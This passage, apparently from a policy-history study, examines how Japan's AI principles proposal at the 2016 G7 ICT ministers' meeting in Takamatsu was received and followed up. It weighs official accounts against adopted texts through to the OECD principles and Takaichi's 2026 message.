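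Timing may explain part of the gap between the proposal and the texts. The experts published their principles only two weeks before the meeting, which officials had been preparing for months. But Japan chaired the meeting and could have pressed for stronger language. AI appears only in a list and in an entry with three sponsors, which suggests that the other governments did not want more or that Japan did not ask them for it.

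### Whether the G7 agreed on AI principles

In March 2018, MIC official Tsuchiya wrote on a slide about Takaichi and the AI guidelines that "the participating countries agreed to her proposal" (*Towards AI Network Society*, 2018). A note about eight principles appears just below that line, so a quick reader could conclude that the G7 had adopted those principles.

The slide supports a weaker claim. Tsuchiya described the proposal as one for G7 countries to lead international discussions toward a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. She called the handout "tentative" and noted that MIC had distributed it before Takaichi spoke. By her account, the countries agreed to hold and lead a discussion.

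MIC's English press release of 30 April 2016 used "we agreed" for the link between IoT bodies but "Japan proposed" for the next item, a study of AI's effects and a discussion of "possible principles". MIC's Japanese report of June 2016 also attributed the idea to Japan. By late that year, MIC staff were writing that the other countries had endorsed Takaichi's proposal.

MIC's description grew firmer over time, from "Japan proposed" to an endorsement and then to "agreed". If no delegation objected to more talks, each version is a fair description of the same event.

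The best evidence from outside the Japanese government is Ed Vaizey's answer at the closing press conference, when a Kyodo News reporter asked him about international rules for AI. According to MIC's transcript, he called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said the discussion had helped push AI up the British government's agenda. He wanted to work with Japan on "refining these principles" and using them. He therefore supported having principles, which went further than the general support for discussion that Takaichi reported, but his wish to refine them implies that he did not consider them finished. He was also speaking only for the British government, which had not sponsored the annex entry on AI.

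He and Takaichi were the only heads of delegation to mention AI, and he did so only when asked. The German and Italian delegates, whose governments had co-sponsored the study, discussed data ownership, standards and internet access but did not mention AI.

Japan's later actions also suggest that the ministers did not adopt the AI principles. Its cabinet revised two national strategies on 20 May and 2 June 2016, and in both it still treated international AI principles as something to be drawn up. Before the G7 ministers met again in 2017, MIC reviewed progress since Takamatsu and listed work on the principles with the OECD among Japan's priorities. MIC also labels the handout "Distributed material" on its page *Result of G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa*, but does not use that label for the three outcome documents.

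In a 2017 passage that Tsuchiya reproduced, G7 ministers referred modestly to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu".

The G7 discussed Japan's eight principles, and its members supported further discussion, but they did not agree on or adopt the principles. The evidence for that support comes mainly from Japanese accounts, since no adopted text commits all seven countries to discussing AI principles.

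### Takaichi on human-level AI

At the press conference, Takaichi said of AI, "it is said that its functionality will some day match human intelligence". She repeated the prediction when NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, asked about the meeting's main outcome. Both times she attributed it to other people and gave no date.

The Nation had written that some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, the year the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave for the singularity. In 2015, MIC's study group had considered the same date, and most of its members doubted it. They thought AI would be better than people at some things by then, but would not match a human being who has a body and lives in a society. They concluded that AI could surpass humans over a longer period.

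Takaichi expected human-level AI to bring "revolutionary change", and wanted the G7 and the wider world to make sure it contributed to human prosperity. She did not present it as a danger or mention loss of control, although her ministry had listed loss of control as a risk two weeks earlier and the handout included a principle of controllability.

The adopted texts contain even less, with nothing about AI matching human intelligence, the possibility of losing control of it, or who should be able to stop it. The closest passage is the promise in paragraph 27 to consider "broader societal and economic implications", which applies equally to 5G.

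## What was done about the commitments after the meeting

In paragraph 33 of the Joint Declaration, the G7 (2016) ministers committed to following up its implementation at later ICT meetings, at each presidency's discretion, and to reviewing the text "if necessary". They also welcomed Italy's intention to call such a meeting in 2017. The annex records Japan's invitation to a mid-term review seminar, which was meant to link the Japanese and Italian presidencies.

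In its slides of 3 June 2016, *Report from G7 Kagawa/Takamatsu ICT Ministers' Meeting* (2016), MIC scheduled the review for October or November. The G7 held it in December, according to MIC's *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*, which does not name the place or the participants. MIC published that report on 31 March 2017, according to its notice *Release of Follow-up Report on G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2017). Italy hosted the next ministers' meeting in Turin on 25 and 26 September 2017.

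### What the host's review found

MIC arranged its follow-up report under the declaration's five headings. The report is more a list of activities than a test of whether members met their commitments, because it neither goes through the commitments and annex entries one by one nor grades any government.

Some of the activities followed from the annex. Japan had invited collaboration among Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in one industry warn each other about cyber threats. In October 2016 it held a workshop in Tokyo for centers from Japan, the United States and Germany. Japanese and American groups that promote the IoT started working together the same month, as Japanese and German ones had in April. MIC listed no similar cooperation with Britain, although Takaichi and Vaizey had agreed at Takamatsu to speed it up. In December the EU and Japan held a forum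 on ICT for ageing societies, with help from Italy and others.

The Takamatsu meeting probably had little to do with other items. The European Parliament approved the EU's first bloc-wide cybersecurity law in July 2016, too soon after the meeting for the ministers to have prompted it. MIC also counted mobile phones under ten dollars as progress on access, but manufacturers deserve most of the credit for those.

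MIC's results page lists only three follow-up events: the Tokyo workshop, a forum on AI and a symposium on high-quality ICT infrastructure. All three match annex entries that Japan sponsored, alone or with others. What became of an entry seems to have depended largely on whether its sponsor kept working on it.

The ministers had also promised to promote their results in other forums. Japan did this at the Internet Governance Forum in Mexico on 6 December 2016, in a one-hour session that Digital Watch reported on. Officials from Germany and the European Commission spoke, as did Kathy Brown of the Internet Society. The German official announced a meeting of G20 digital ministers in Düsseldorf in April 2017, where the G7 members could raise the same subjects with China and Russia.

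### What the leaders took up at Ise-Shima

The G7 leaders met less than four weeks after the ICT ministers. The *Group of Seven Ise-Shima Leaders' Declaration* (2016) has a section headed "Cyber" that backs the free flow of information, human rights online and the multi-stakeholder approach. The leaders also set up a G7 working group on cyber policy, mainly to promote security and stability.

The G7 leaders took much more from Takamatsu in their annex, *G7 Principles and Actions on Cyber*. They copied into it, word for word, three paragraphs of the Joint Declaration, on cross-border data, privacy, and intellectual property. The leaders thus endorsed the clauses on data localization and source code within a month of the meeting, with all the qualifications unchanged.

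In the annex, the leaders did not name the Joint Declaration and gave the Charter one sentence, in which they "welcome" its adoption. They gave stronger support to some other ministers' work in the main declaration, where they "endorse" the Toyama Framework, on the reuse of materials, and the Kitakyushu Initiative, on energy security. They left the aim of 1.5 billion new internet users out of both the cyber section and the annex, and wrote more generally of "bridging digital divides".

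Neither the leaders' declaration nor the cyber annex includes Takaichi's proposal for an international discussion of AI principles, or mentions AI at all. The closest phrase in the annex is "emerging technologies", which the leaders described as a driver of growth and jobs.

### Testing the aim of 1.5 billion new users

The ministers promised only to try to prompt efforts towards 1.5 billion new users by 2020, but later statistics can show whether the world reached that number.

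The ministers did not give a starting figure for their aim of bringing 1,500 million more people online by 2020. In its June 2016 slides, MIC put the number of internet users in 2015 at 3,186 million. On that baseline, the world reached the aim if the ITU's estimate for 2020 is at least 4,686 million.

Other starting figures give different totals.

| Starting figure | Source | Total needed in 2020 |
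|---|---|---|
| "A little over 3 billion" | Ansip, at the closing press conference | A little over 4.5 billion |
| 3.186 billion (2015) | MIC's slides | 4.686 billion |
| 3.5 billion (2016) | MIC's follow-up report, citing the ITU | 5.0 billion |

The figure for 2015 is the most sensible baseline, since it was the latest for a full year when the ministers met. The required total would be almost half a billion people lower starting from Ansip's round number than starting from 2016, so someone could choose between those baselines to declare success or failure.

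The aim required an average of 300 million new internet users a year from 2015 to 2020, and the number of users rose by about that much in 2016. MIC thought this pace might be sufficient, but warned that the remaining regions could be harder to connect. About 81% of people in developed countries were already online, compared with 40% in developing countries and 15% in the least developed. Adding 300 million users a year would have brought the total to about 4.7 billion in 2020, just enough to meet the target if counted from 2015 but 300 million short if counted from 2016.

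The test is further complicated because user numbers are estimates, and the ITU revises its figures for past years when it gets better data. If, to use invented numbers, it later lowered its 2015 figure to 3.0 billion and put 2020 at 4.6 billion, the 2020 figure would be 86 million below the fixed total of 4.686 billion, but the number of users would have grown by 1.6 billion, more than the ministers wanted. Measuring the growth is fairer, because the aim was about new users and both figures come from the same edition of the data. Comparing a 2015 figure from an old edition with a 2020 figure from a new one mixes real growth with changes in the estimates.

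Even a clear success would not show that the G7 had caused it. According to MIC's slides, the number of users grew by 1,163 million in the five years before Takamatsu, from 2,023 million in 2010 to 3,186 million in 2015. The same growth over the next five years would have supplied more than three-quarters of the 1.5 billion. The G7 could be credited with at most part of the remaining 337 million, because cheaper phones, competition between operators and the move online during the covid-19 pandemic could also explain faster growth.

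To isolate the G7's effect, a researcher would need to compare places where its members had financed networks or changed policy with similar places where they had not. Even then, some of the difference would be due to the American Global Connect Initiative, which was already running before the ministers met.

### From eight AI principles to nine

MIC pursued the AI proposal even though the leaders had not taken it up. In its June 2016 slides, MIC listed five plans for further work, the first of which was to study networked AI and start discussions on principles. Later that year it set up the Conference toward AI Network Society, an advisory group with members from industry and universities. In March 2017 Japan held an international forum on the subject with G7 members and international organisations.

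MIC then passed its priorities to Italy in the follow-up report. In the English version, AI came fourth of five, and Japan offered to lead a "discussion over development principles" with bodies such as the OECD. In its one-page Japanese summary, *G７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合フォローアップ報告書*, MIC put AI first and wrote of drawing up guidelines jointly with the OECD, so Japanese readers saw a more ambitious plan than the other G7 governments did. In the English report, MIC also suggested that the G7 might need to focus on the benefits of networked AI.

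MIC announced the advisory group's finished draft on 28 July 2017 in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017), under the title "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". The draft has nine principles. Under the new one, collaboration, developers should pay attention to whether AI systems can connect to one another and work together.

The group wanted governments, companies and others to share the guidelines as "non-binding soft law", according to Tsuchiya's slides. Soft law means norms that people are expected to follow but courts won't enforce. The group also wanted to avoid an "excessive burden on developers", stay neutral between technologies and keep revising the text.

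According to Tsuchiya's summary, the group also softened some of the original eight principles. In the 2016 handout, developers would "ensure" that humans could control an AI system. In the 2017 draft, they should "pay attention to" its controllability. The wording on transparency and security changed in the same way. The safety principle was broadened slightly to cover damage to property as well as injury and death, but developers were still only asked to take these harms into consideration. These changes left the wording on control almost as weak as the wording on safety.

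### The Turin ministers and the OECD

Two months later, the G7's ICT and industry ministers met in Turin. Japan sent Shinsuke Okuno, a state minister. MIC wrote in *Results of G7 ICT and Industry Ministerial Meeting* (2017) that the meeting "took over the discussion" from Takamatsu. The main subject was the use of digital technology in industry, as indicated by the title of the G7 (2017) declaration, *Making the Next Production Revolution Inclusive, Open and Secure*.

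AI featured much more prominently than it had in 2016. The ministers wrote that it could bring "immense benefits", shared a vision of "human-centric" AI and gave it its own annex. There they credited Takamatsu with starting the debate, mentioned Japan's guidelines in brackets as an example of the events that had helped people to exchange views, and recognised a need for "further information sharing and discussion". This is good evidence that the other members regarded Takamatsu as the start of the G7's debate on AI, but no evidence that they accepted the nine principles, which they cited without endorsing.

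On 26 and 27 October 2017 the OECD and MIC held a conference on AI policy in Paris. In March 2018 the G7 innovation ministers, meeting in Montréal, planned to promote talks on AI among governments, companies and others with the OECD's support, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The results were to inform later G7 policy discussions.

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted AI principles at its Osaka summit the next month. Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist at Toyo University, wrote in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023) that international discussions began after Japan's proposal at Takamatsu, "leading to the establishment" of both sets of principles. Tagui Ichikawa made a more limited claim in *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, writing that Japan had been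 "actively involved" in forming the OECD principles since 2016.

Both accounts get the order of events right, but neither shows how much Japan changed the result. Sakamura gave the link one sentence in a paper about generative AI. Ichikawa identified no principle, phrase or decision at the OECD that came from Japan. Stronger evidence would be a drafting record showing that Japan's text survived, or an account by OECD negotiators that credits the Takamatsu proposal.

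Similar wording would not settle the question either. The Japanese experts had worked from earlier OECD guidelines, so the two sets of AI principles could resemble each other because both drew on those guidelines. Other groups were also writing principles at the time. Sakamura mentioned the Asilomar AI Principles, which a group of experts published in 2017.

The OECD also influenced Japan. Ichikawa wrote that Japan's Cabinet Office published its "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" in March 2019 to address issues surrounding the OECD's principles. According to Ichikawa, Japan concentrated on getting other countries to agree on core principles because it could not set standards through the size of its AI industry, as the United States could, or lead global standard-setting, as the EU did.

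Japan probably helped put AI principles on the OECD's agenda. It announced that it wanted to work with the OECD, co-organised the Paris conference and kept raising the subject in the G7. The evidence that Japan shaped the content of the OECD AI Principles is much weaker.

### Takaichi's message of March 2026

Japan next held the G7 presidency in 2023, after ChatGPT had made generative AI a subject of public concern. At their Hiroshima summit that May, the G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on international rules for advanced AI systems. They issued guiding principles and a code of conduct on 30 October, according to the timeline in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Japan later set up a Friends Group for governments that support the process. The group had 66 members by March 2026, as MIC reported in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of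 the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. When the Friends Group met in Tokyo on 15 March 2026, State Minister Noriko Horiuchi read out a message in which Takaichi traced Japan's work on AI back to Takamatsu. The Japanese and English versions of the message differ on what happened there.

In the Japanese text of her message, *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (2026), Takaichi says that at the 2016 meeting she called for international discussion of AI's effects and of development principles, and "compiled the 'AI development principles'" (「ＡＩ開発原則」を取りまとめました). A listener could easily conclude that the ministers agreed on principles at Takamatsu. In the provisional English translation, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), she says she proposed discussions, "leading to the compilation of the 'AI R&D Guidelines'".

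The English wording is closer to what happened. MIC's experts had written the eight principles before the ministers met, and MIC's advisory group published the draft guidelines 15 months after the meeting. The G7 compiled neither the principles nor the guidelines. The Japanese sentence is defensible only if it refers to the work of Takaichi's ministry, which it does not make clear.

In the next sentence, the English version makes the stronger claim, with Takaichi saying that Japan contributed to later international discussions "under these guiding principles". This suggests that the 2017 guidelines governed Japan's work up to the Hiroshima AI Process. The Japanese phrase, このような考えの下, means only "on the basis of this kind of thinking". The Japanese wording is easier to defend, since Japan did keep promoting voluntary, internationally shared principles for AI from 2016 to 2023.
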